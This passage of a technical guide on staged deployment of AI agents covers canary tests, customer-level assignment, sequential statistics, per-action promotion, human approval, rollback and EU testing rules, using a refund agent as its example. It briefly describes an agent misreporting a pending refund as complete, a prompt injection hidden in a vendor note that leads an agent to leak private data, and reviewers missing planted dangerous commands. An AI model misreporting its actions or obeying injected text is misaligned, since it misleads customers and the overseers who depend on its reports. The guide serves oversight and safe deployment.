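| 1% of traffic, capped refunds | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 1% of traffic, no cap | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |

The shop could lose eight times as much with the uncapped 1% canary as with the capped 5% canary. If nobody notices wrong refunds for a week, the shop could lose up to $35,000 with the capped 1% canary. These figures assume the candidate gets every decision wrong, and the expected loss is far lower.

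The traffic share is even less informative for an agent that restarts servers. An agent that handles 1% of alerts might restart the database that every customer uses, causing an outage for all of them.

### A simulated refund and a real customer

In a canary with the candidate's writes still off, the interceptor blocks refunds just as it does in a shadow test. Reporting a simulated success is safe in a shadow test because no customer reads the candidate's confirmation, but it does harm in a canary because the candidate then tells real customers that their blocked refunds went through.

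Suppose the customer with the broken kettle is in the canary group. The candidate requests a $45 refund, the interceptor blocks it and reports success, and the candidate tells the customer the money is on its way. A week later the customer has received nothing and writes again. The employee who answers finds no refund in the records and may think the customer is mistaken. But the test log contains a correct decision and a polite confirmation, so a scoring program would pass the run.

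| Interceptor's result | What the candidate can tell the customer | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | The refund is on its way | Nothing |
| Pending | The request is waiting for approval | An employee decides later |
| Real result | The refund has gone through, or the reason it hasn't | An employee or the incumbent has already decided |

One remedy is to have a person or the incumbent perform the write. If a person does it, the interceptor queues the candidate's request, an employee checks it and makes the refund, and the interceptor returns the real result to the candidate. At two minutes per request, 100 customers a day would take an employee about three hours and 20 minutes. The customer also has to wait for the employee before the candidate can finish the conversation.

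The interceptor can instead return "pending" immediately, with a note that no money has moved, so the candidate can tell the customer that the request is waiting for approval. Somebody still has to handle the request, because a customer whose pending refund is never handled is no better off than one who received a false confirmation. The shop should set a deadline for each decision and have ordinary software send the final confirmation after the payment goes through.

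A candidate may still tell the customer that a pending refund is complete. The shop can hold back messages that mention a completed refund when the payment record shows none, though a simple text rule will miss some wordings. These messages are important test results because the candidate had accurate information and misreported it.

Even when its other writes are disabled, the candidate's messages are real actions. If it promises $54 instead of $45, the customer sees that promise, and the shop may have to honor it. Returning "pending" also means that the candidate's behavior after a successful payment isn't tested. To test that, the operator has to enable real refunds, usually after enabling less risky actions, and accept the exposure in the table above.

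### Assignment by customer

If a customer replies to the canary and the control handles that reply, the canary has influenced the control's results, as Google points out. This would happen often at a refund desk, where one case can take several messages.

Suppose the shop sends a random 5% of messages to the candidate, and a customer writes four messages. The candidate has a 19% chance of handling at least one of them ($1 - 0.95^4$), but only a 1 in 160,000 chance of handling all four, so hardly any case would show how the candidate works by itself.

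Assigning whole customers is better. The shop's software can use a fixed scrambling rule to convert each customer's ID into a number from 0 to 99, then send customers with numbers 0 to 4 to the candidate. A customer who complains next week will reach the candidate again, and the shop will count the complaint against the right version. Each new canary needs a new scrambling rule, or the same 5% of customers will be the first to get every faulty version. Cases already open when the canary starts should stay with the incumbent.

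Assigning traffic by session is enough when one session doesn't affect the next. For a server agent, the equivalent unit is an incident, from the first alert until the service works again. Google similarly advises that when a job passes through several stages, either the canary or the control should handle all of them.

### What the two groups share

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can still affect each other. Suppose the candidate transfers 40% of its cases to employees, while the incumbent transfers 20%. All these cases join the same queue, so the control group's customers also wait longer. Comparing waiting times would then make the candidate look better than it is.

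The size of this effect depends on the canary's share of traffic. The incumbent alone would transfer 2,000 out of 10,000 cases a day. A 1% canary adds 20 transfers a day, which employees may not notice, but a 50% canary adds 1,000. A good result at 1% therefore doesn't show that employees could keep up after a full release.

Since both groups can get worse together, Google advises checking absolute targets as well as the difference between the groups. The shop might require that 95% of all customers get an answer within a day, whichever version handles them. An automated comparison may omit this check. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, but judges them only by whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control.

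Davidovich and Chamley recommend using a fresh copy of the current version as the control, started at the same time as the canary and given the same amount of traffic. Servers that have run for weeks have full caches, which may make the canary look slow by comparison. If an employee currently does the work, the shop can use a random group of customers, the same size as the canary group, as the control.

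Davidovich and Chamley suggest two tests of the canary analysis itself. A canary running the same version as production should pass, and a version with a deliberate fault should fail. A shop shouldn't let a deliberately faulty agent refund real customers, but it can run the second test on old logs with planted faults.

### How long to wait

Google says a canary has to last at least as long as one complete unit of work. A refund case can stay open while the customer posts the item back, and the customer may not notice a mistake until they read their card statement. If complaints about wrong refunds arrive ten days after the decision, a seven-day canary will end before any come in, however bad the candidate agent is.

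The shop could assign customers to the candidate for 14 days, then stop giving it new cases and watch for complaints for another 30 days. The final verdict would come on day 44.

The shop should also compare complaints about cases that the two groups opened on the same days. Today's complaints about the incumbent may concern refunds from any time in the past month, but a new candidate has handled only a few days of cases, so it will look better even if it makes mistakes just as often.

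Old data can also make a candidate look worse. In Google's example, a 30-minute canary uses a measure of errors over the past hour, so errors from before the canary began can make it fail. The measure should cover a period no longer than the canary.

### The chance of seeing a fault

If sessions are independent, a fault that affects 0.1% of them has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 sessions ($1 - 0.999^{500}$) and a 95% chance in 3,000, consistent with the rule of three. At 100 customers a day, collecting those sessions takes 5 and 30 days. If reviewers catch only half of such faults, the chance of finding at least one in 3,000 sessions drops to 78%.

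Comparing two rare failure rates takes far longer than seeing one failure. Suppose the incumbent makes a harmful mistake in 0.05% of sessions and the candidate in 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary test at the 5% significance level, the shop would need about 47,000 sessions in each group. A 1% canary would take more than 15 months to collect that many.

Common problems are much easier to compare. If 10% of the incumbent's customers write again within a week and 13% of the candidate's do, about 1,800 customers in each group are enough to detect the difference. A 1% canary would reach that number in 18 days, and it would take another week to see who writes again.

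Davidovič and Beyer found that good measures of a system's health were surprisingly rare. The best ones stay stable when the system works and change sharply when it doesn't. Adding more measures can make a test less reliable, because each one can raise a false alarm. With 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good candidate has a 46% chance of failing at least one.

### Looking at the results every day

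An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tester checks the result once. Most teams check a canary every day so they can stop it quickly if something goes wrong. If they apply the same test each time and stop at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 25% with 20.

The rate rises because random differences come and go, and each look is another chance for one to cross the threshold. The results overlap from day to day, so the rate is lower than the 64% that 20 separate experiments would give. Daily looks are just as misleading for a team hoping to prove its new agent is better, since the team may stop the test on a day when chance favors the agent.

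A sequential test allows the tester to look at any time without raising the false alarm rate above a chosen limit. A simple version follows from the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent handle equal numbers of cases, and complaints arrive one at a time. If the two are equally good, each complaint is equally likely to concern either of them. The shop starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each complaint about the candidate, and halves it for each complaint about the incumbent:

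$$S = 1.5^{c} \times 0.5^{b}$$

where $c$ and $b$ are the numbers of complaints about the candidate and the incumbent. The shop stops the canary if the score ever reaches 20.

When the two versions are equally good, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So the false alarm rate stays at or below 5%, even if the shop checks after every complaint.

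If the first eight complaints all concern the candidate, the score reaches 25.6 and the canary stops. Ten complaints about the candidate and one about the incumbent give a score of 28.8. An ordinary one-sided test with a single planned look would need only five complaints, all about the candidate, so the shop responds somewhat more slowly in exchange for being able to keep looking.

The multipliers suit a candidate that draws three times as many complaints as the incumbent. If the candidate draws only 1.5 times as many, the score tends to fall, and the test may never raise an alarm. The shop can choose multipliers closer to 1 to catch smaller differences, but the test then needs more complaints. The shop should also count each customer only once, to keep the complaints independent.

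Google's Canary Analysis Service returns a single pass or fail verdict from at least five minutes of data, using ordinary statistical tests or rules that imitate how a person would compare two graphs. Because it does not use a sequential test, a team that requested a new verdict every day would increase its overall chance of a false positive.

Davidovič and Beyer describe a related danger in their system, which learns from past releases which changes are normal. If a team keeps retrying a release that fails, the system eventually treats the dangerous behavior as normal and passes the release. They also warn that relative comparisons work very badly when the usual value is zero. On most days, a well-run refund desk makes no payments to the wrong person, so the shop should set a fixed limit for such mistakes and stop the canary after one confirmed case, without waiting for a statistical test.

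### Tools for live comparisons

Companies now sell tools for this kind of test. Datadog, for example, has added Online Experiments to its monitoring product for agents. According to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026), teams can use it to compare agent versions on production traffic instead of relying only on prepared test sets.

Amazon's cloud service can divide traffic between agent versions by weight. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends setting limits in advance for measures such as task completion, false statements and choice of tools. A version that misses a limit does not go into production. After release, an alarm can automatically restore the previous version within minutes if quality falls too far. A shop that divides traffic this way must still keep each customer on one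 version.

Automatic rollback works for problems that show up quickly, such as failed tool calls, but it can't respond to a complaint that arrives ten days later. It may also interrupt a customer's case, and the incumbent then needs to see what the candidate promised and which refunds are pending. If a refund request has timed out, the incumbent must reuse that request's idempotency key when retrying, or the customer may receive the money twice.

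AWS advises teams to trigger a rollback deliberately before they depend on it. For a refund agent, a useful drill would include a half-finished conversation and a refund whose outcome is unknown.

### Scripted probes

In some monitoring tools, a "canary" is a script that repeats a task on a schedule with a test account. For example, a script could write to the refund desk every ten minutes about a test order that always qualifies for a $1 refund, then check the answer. This is not canary traffic because no real customer takes part.

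Such probes can help explain a change in the canary's results. Google gives the example of a "page not found" error, which can mean that a user followed a bad link or that the server has wrongly stopped serving the page. Regular requests for a page that should exist help distinguish the two. At the refund desk, a rise in refusals might mean that more customers are asking too late or that the agent can no longer read the refund policy. If the agent also refuses the test order, the policy lookup is a likely cause.

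The shop should leave probes out of the canary's statistics. One probe every ten minutes makes 144 a day, more than the 100 real customers in a 1% canary. If the candidate fails 5 of those customers and passes every probe, including the probes lowers the measured failure rate from 5% to about 2%.

### EU rules for real-world tests

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on the market or into service. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the rules could cover a bank's agent that decides who gets a loan. They normally wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent.

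The company must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If national law allows approval by silence, the plan counts as approved when the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The company also has to register the test and have qualified people oversee it. A test can last up to six months, with one six-month extension if the company notifies the authority and explains why it needs more time. The company must report serious incidents, and if it can't reduce the danger immediately, it has to suspend or end the test. It is liable for any damage under existing liability law.

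People must give informed consent before they take part, except in some law enforcement tests. They must first learn the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, according to *Article 61*, Mishcon de Reya's reprint of the consent rule. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. This consent is separate from consent to the use of personal data, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*.

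Under these rules, a bank can't send 1% of loan applicants to a candidate agent without asking them. It can ask applicants to take part and randomly divide those who agree between the candidate and the incumbent. The comparison is still fair, but the results may not hold for people who declined.

The company must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. An employee can overturn a loan refusal, but a payment that has left the bank may be hard to recover. This condition is easier to meet if a person has to approve the candidate's writes. The EU AI Act makes no explicit exception for tests whose outputs have no effect, so the company shouldn't assume that a shadow test of a high-risk agent is exempt.

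The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Member states may also allow real-world tests for other products, including machinery. The regulation also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Until those dates, the conditions for testing a high-risk agent apply, but most requirements for the finished product do not.

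## Promoting action paths one stage at a time

A candidate can be ready for some of its actions and not for others. It may look up orders almost perfectly, pay small refunds about as well as an employee, and write messages that employees keep having to correct. If the shop grants a single permission for the whole agent, it has to either block the lookups or let the agent send bad messages. It can avoid that choice by granting permission separately for each action path.

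### Why one permission per agent is too coarse

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, graded by reversibility and consequence. Drafting a text for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. An agent that reads records all day without supervision takes less risky actions than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click, though access to sensitive data can still make the read-only agent dangerous.

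Even a single tool can be too broad a unit to promote at once. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns each call a risk tier based on both the tool and the values passed to it, so two calls to the same tool can fall into different tiers. A refund tool can pay $20 or $2,000, so the shop can treat small and large refunds as separate action paths. The limit on small refunds should apply to the total refunded on an order, because otherwise the candidate could avoid it by refunding a $90 order in two payments of $45.

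The main objection to separate permissions is that harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file contains what the user wanted to keep private. A refund agent that is allowed to read customer records and send emails could similarly email one customer another's address.

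Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and blocking the actions it flagged cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. A shop should therefore test a risky pair of action paths together before enabling the second one.

### Reversibility, size of loss and speed of detection

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether the operator can compensate for each action fully, partly or not at all. Actions that the operator can't compensate for, such as sending an email, need explicit authorization. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also distinguishes restoring data from undoing the consequences. For example, restoring a deleted address from a backup doesn't bring back a parcel that has already gone to the wrong house.

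The shop can combine reversibility with the other two factors in a rough estimate:

$$\text{loss before detection} = w \times L \times T$$

Here $w$ is the number of wrong actions a day, $L$ is the average loss from each after the shop has undone what it can, and $T$ is the number of days until somebody notices. Suppose a fault makes 1% of the actions on every path wrong. With invented but plausible figures for a shop that handles 10,000 requests a day, the ranking looks like this:

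| Action path | Wrong actions a day | Loss from each | Days until noticed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal case note | 100 | $0.50 | 1 | $50 |
| Message to a customer | 100 | $5 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Refund up to $50 | 60 | $30 | 10 | $18,000 |
| Refund above $50 | 10 | $400 | 10 | $40,000 |

The shop would normally enable the paths from top to bottom. It can also make a path safer by finding mistakes sooner. A nightly program that compared every refund with the order record and the refund policy might reduce the time to find a mistake from ten days to one, and the loss on small refunds to $1,800. It would catch a second refund for the same kettle, but not a false claim with a convincing photo.

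Average losses can also mislead. A message that reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner is extremely rare, but the shop can't compensate for it. The shop should therefore look at the worst case on each path as well as the total loss.

### GitHub's ladder

GitHub recommends promoting an automated workflow through four stages. It states the questions for the two middle stages, and readers can infer those for the first and last from what the workflow is allowed to do at each.

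| Rung | Question | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Is its analysis sound? | The agent lists customers who seem to be owed money |
| Previewed writes | What would it do? | The agent prepares refunds that nobody pays |
| Real writes to a safe target | Does the real write work correctly? | The agent refunds the shop's own test orders |
| Production writes | Can the shop trust it with real cases? | The agent refunds customers |

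A good result at one middle stage can't replace a good result at the other. The agent might choose the right refund but send it in the wrong currency, or correctly execute a payment to somebody who isn't owed anything. GitHub treats the safe target as optional, for when previews are too weak a test. Refunds qualify because duplicates and permissions matter. GitHub also warns against treating the safe target as a new standard of truth. Real cases and trustworthy corrections by people should remain the reference.

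The step from the third rung to the fourth is very large for a refund agent, which goes straight from refunding only the shop's own test orders to being able to refund any customer. A support system at the technology company T-Tech shows how to divide that step into smaller ones.

### From suggestions to automation at T-Tech

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system with three stages. In the first, software logs what support employees see and do, typically for a week. The team then trains a small language model on the logs to predict an employee's next action. In offline tests, this model chose the right tool 79% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model they tried with only a prompt.

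In the second stage, the model moves through the screens by itself but only suggests critical actions, such as sending a message or closing a conversation. The employee accepts the suggestion or does something else. Over one week, acceptance depended heavily on the type of action:

| Suggested action | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Transfer the conversation | 91.7% |
| Click a control | 86.7% |
| Close the conversation | 84.8% |
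| Send a free-text message | 50.8% |

These figures are strong evidence for separate permissions, since a single average would hide how often employees rejected the messages. But they don't measure harm. A wrong transfer mostly wastes time, while closing a case too early can leave a customer without help.

Employees sometimes reject acceptable suggestions. Borovkov and colleagues sorted 9,370 rejections from four days into seven groups, had people examine 100 from each, and used the results to estimate the reasons for all the rejections. In an estimated 37.2% of cases, the suggestion was acceptable, but the employee preferred another wording, carried out an optional check or followed a different valid procedure. Another 43.2% were the model's mistakes, and 6.9% involved information or actions unavailable to it, such as photos and phone calls. The remaining 12.7% fitted no clear pattern. Acceptance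 rates therefore leave out some usable suggestions, and they may include unusable ones if employees accept some without reading them.

In the third stage, the system carries out some critical actions without asking. A second model, the critic, learns from the accepted and rejected suggestions and gives each new one a score $c$ between 0 and 1. The system acts only if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$, which the team sets so that

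$$P(\text{employee would accept} \mid c \ge \tau) \ge 0.9$$

or whatever other target the business chooses. Suppose 800 of 1,000 past suggestions scored at least 0.6 and employees accepted 680 of them, which is 85%. If 500 scored at least 0.8 and employees accepted 455, that is 91%. The team would set the threshold at 0.8 and send the other half of the suggestions to an employee.

The team first estimates the threshold on stored suggestions, then adjusts it during a calibration period in which an employee still reviews the final action of every session. This calibration matters because, in an offline test, employees had accepted only 74.7% of the actions the critic approved, compared with 70.8% when the first model's confidence served as the score. Reaching 90% would require a stricter threshold and leave more work to employees.

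Borovkov and colleagues then ran three live A/B tests, comparing the average time employees actively spent on each customer:

| Compared with | Customers per group | Before | With automation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees alone | 15,500 | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | 39% |
| Scripted chatbot and employees | 77,000 | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | 16% |
| Same system with final confirmation | 17,000 | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | 20% |

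For the last comparison, the paper reports a 25% reduction, which is the saving divided by the new time instead of the old one.

The system completed 45% of sessions without an employee. That figure may overstate its performance, because a session also counts as automated if the customer doesn't reply before a time limit, and some of those customers may have given up. Trained evaluators found no significant difference between the groups in how correctly cases were resolved. Because they scored a random sample of conversations, they could easily have missed a rare but expensive mistake.

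The paper is also unclear about whether the system can send messages without a person's approval. It describes sending a message as a critical action that the system can take with the critic's approval, but its ethics statement lists messages among the high-risk actions that always need a person's approval. The results are good evidence for automating routine procedures but weaker evidence for automating conversation or payments.

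### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compares two stages on one live system, a personal trading agent that uses real market prices but no real money. Every night the agent reviews its day and can propose changes to its own trading rules. Software checks that each change has the right form and is based on the current version of the rules. The agent can't raise its own permissions or switch off the monitoring of a strategy, so it can't promote itself.

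For the first two and a half weeks, every proposal needed approval from Zhang, who operates the agent. Zhang approved four of the six. One of those four fixed a serious bug: the limits on a holding's size used percentages, while the rest of the strategy used decimals. A 12% limit was entered as 12, which meant 1,200%, so it could never take effect.

Zhang vetoed the other two proposals, although both had passed every automatic check. After prices had risen, the agent proposed buying closer to the current price. Zhang believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for them to fall. Checking the form of a proposal could not have settled that disagreement. Zhang and Li don't report how the trades would have turned out, so we can't tell whether the vetoes were right.

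The median wait for approval was 8.8 hours, and the longest was more than three days. For the next five weeks, the agent's own proposals took effect within about two minutes if they passed the checks, and all 56 passed. Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added in this way, a median of eight days after they took effect. Zhang may have removed some for other reasons, but the removals suggest that much of the review still happened after the rules took effect.

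The action path determines whether reviewing an action afterward is good enough. An operator can delete a bad trading rule after eight days, but that won't reverse any trades it caused. If a refund desk reviewed payments eight days after making them, it would often have to ask customers to return money they had already spent.

The worst problems got past the automatic checks in both periods. In one case, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for days, so nothing was monitoring their stop-losses (orders to sell when a price falls too far), although every screen showed the strategies as normal. Zhang found this by hand. The study had only one operator and the market was changing, so it can't establish which period was safer, but it shows that a person can catch problems for which nobody has written a check.

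### How much a person's approval is worth

Employee approval may be less safe as an intermediate stage than it looks, because people approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 98% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% of them.

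Planted mistakes provide better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

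Reviewers do better when they can see what an action will cause. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact values of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
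| Values, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers may also have been more alert than an employee who sees one bad refund in a hundred.

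Standing rules are one way to reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the agent's task. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, but they chose "ask" for 81.4% of these rules and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a traveler might welcome a $25 lounge pass they hadn't requested.

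Fatigue also appears in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts showed commands but not their effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or time pressure rather than growing trust.

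The best argument for keeping approval is that an employee may know something the agent doesn't, as Zhang did. Approval also leaves a record of who authorized an action, which *RecSys Factory* treats as a compliance requirement. Its system disables the approve button when the model's confidence is below 0.4, so the person has to work out a solution. For a refund desk, these benefits justify approval as a temporary stage, but the shop has to measure how well approval works.

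Hsu and colleagues recommend occasionally inserting wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. The interceptor can block these planted payments whatever the reviewer decides. The shop can then correct the candidate's measured error rate for the mistakes that reviewers miss, as it does with planted faults in the logs. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The shop should do the same and not count those approvals as evidence.

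### Demotion, rollback and compensation

When something goes wrong, the shop has three separate jobs. Demotion reduces what the agent may do next, rollback restores an earlier version of the agent, and compensation repairs the damage it has already done.

Demotion can be limited to one type of issue. T-Tech divides its traffic by type of issue and tracks measures such as customer satisfaction and how often employees reject the end of a session. If a measure crosses its limit for one type, employees take over that type's critical actions again, while automation continues for the others. The team then retrains both models on recent cases and recalibrates the threshold before trying to automate those actions again. Types of issue with too few examples stay at the suggestion stage.

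Zhang and Li's trading agent has a similar safeguard. If the account loses more than a set share of its peak value, the agent's proposals need approval again until a person resets the system. Losses never reached that level, so the safeguard hasn't been tested in live use. Still, it follows the sound principle that software should be able to demote an action path immediately, but only a person should promote it again.

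For rollback, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping every version of the agent's prompts, tool permissions and decision limits. The team should return to a version it has marked as reliable, because the previous one may be only an hour old and equally faulty. AWS sets a five-minute target for the rollback and advises practicing it every quarter.

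Neither measure recovers a refund that the agent has already paid. Compensation pairs an action with another that offsets it, such as a flight booking with a cancellation. The idea comes from sagas, a database technique that divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each with its own step for undoing it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the paper's software first retries and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it uses a log of tool calls to cancel the bookings, starting with those that depend on others.

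Perera and colleagues leave recovery planning to ordinary code because a model is more likely to make a mistake after several failures have filled its context. On complex problems, their approach was 1.5 to 8 times more efficient, in both time and text processed, than having a language model plan the recovery.

If the software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That would be dangerous at a refund desk, where the software would treat an email as harmless because it can't be undone. A shop should instead assume that such tools have side effects and require approval before an agent uses them.

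Compensation is also an action path with its own risks. To recover a mistaken $45 refund, the shop might have to charge the customer's card again, and charging the wrong person would be worse than losing the $45. An employee should approve every such charge, and the shop may do better to let the customer keep a small refund.

### A promotion table for small refunds

Suppose 6,000 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests qualify for a refund of $50 or less, and the average refund is $30. The table gives one reasonable set of rules for this action path. A serious mistake means paying the wrong person or paying twice. The shop should set the numbers in these rules before it sees any results.

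| Stage | Gate to enter | Cap | Demote or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test with simulated refunds | The interceptor blocks every deliberate test write | No real refunds | Any real write gets through |
| Real refunds of test orders | 3,000 shadow sessions with a refund and no serious mistake; at least 450 of 500 old false claims not paid without further evidence | The shop's own orders | A refund reaches any other order |
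| Employee approves each refund | 50 test refunds, each paid exactly once, including 10 with the provider's reply withheld | 5% of customers, $50 per order | One serious mistake, or reviewers catch under 80% of planted mistakes |
| No approval, 1% of customers | 3,000 reviewed refunds; corrected error rate no higher than the employees' | $50 per order, $3,000 a day | One serious mistake, or the daily cap is reached |
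| No approval, 10% of customers | 14 days of new cases and 30 days of waiting, with complaints no worse than the control group's | $50 per order, $22,000 a day | As above, or the sequential test on complaints raises an alarm |
| No approval, all small refunds | The same gate again, at 10% | $50 per order, $220,000 a day | As above, with nightly checks and sampled reviews in place of the control group |

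The approval stage can safely include more customers than the one after it, because an employee reviews every payment. At 5% of traffic, the employee reviews 300 refunds a day. At 33 seconds each, this takes less than three hours a day, and the shop reaches 3,000 refunds in ten days.

Suppose the reviewers reject 24 of the 3,000 (0.8%) as wrong and catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes. The corrected error rate is then 1%. If employees make mistakes in 1.5% of such refunds, the candidate passes. At 1% of traffic, it will make about four wrong payments a week, which will cost the shop at most $210.

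The daily caps are well above the usual totals of $1,800, $18,000 and $180,000, so an ordinary busy day won't trigger them. They are meant to stop a sudden surge of refunds that might otherwise continue all night.

The other action paths follow their own schedules. Order lookups are live from the first shadow test. Case notes can skip most of the stages because employees can correct them. An ordinary program can send the standard confirmation email, while the candidate's free-text messages need approval until employees stop rewriting them. Refunds above $50 may never leave the approval stage. Server restarts may never leave it either, because they are too infrequent to produce 3,000 reviewed cases in a reasonable time.

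### Changes that void earlier evidence

All this evidence concerns one particular version of the agent under particular conditions. Hsu and colleagues recommend giving it an expiry date, together with a list of changes that would void it sooner. Their list includes a new area of work, a more consequential type of action, new access, the removal of an important safeguard, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behavior. Applied to the refund agent, the rules might look like this:

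| Change | What the old evidence still shows | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Little about any path | Shadow test, on every path |
| New prompt | Little about the paths it covers, usually all of them | Shadow test, on those paths |
| New tool schema, such as amounts in cents instead of dollars | How the agent decides, but not whether it pays the right amount | Shadow test with an updated simulator, then test orders |
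| Higher refund limit | How it handles refunds below the old limit | Shadow test, for the larger refunds only |
| Removed safeguard | Only results that didn't depend on it | Employee approval |

Teams are more likely to underestimate prompt changes than other changes because the code stays the same. AWS's list of common mistakes includes treating prompt changes as low-risk. A quick edit, such as adding "be generous with loyal customers" to a prompt, could change thousands of refunds.

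Microsoft points out that an agent can also get worse without any change to its code when customers start asking for new things. Before blaming the agent, a team should check whether a tool has been failing, the mix of requests has shifted, or the scoring has changed. If the scoring program is new, the team has to rescore the old logs with it before comparing results.

Teams can accidentally release the wrong version. In the Foundry service covered by Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, traffic goes to the newest version by default, so a team that creates a candidate before pinning the current version can expose users to the candidate. Microsoft advises recording the exact version tested and promoting that one, rather than whichever is newest.

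A new model that starts from the beginning needs about 16 weeks to get permission for all small refunds, with two weeks of shadow testing, ten days of approval and two canary stages of 44 days each. A shop that replaced its model every three months and started over each time would never have a model with that permission.

The old version can keep its permissions while the new version starts with none and moves up through the stages. This works only while the model's supplier keeps the old version available. If the supplier withdraws it in week ten, the shop should require approval for small refunds again until the new version has passed the remaining gates.
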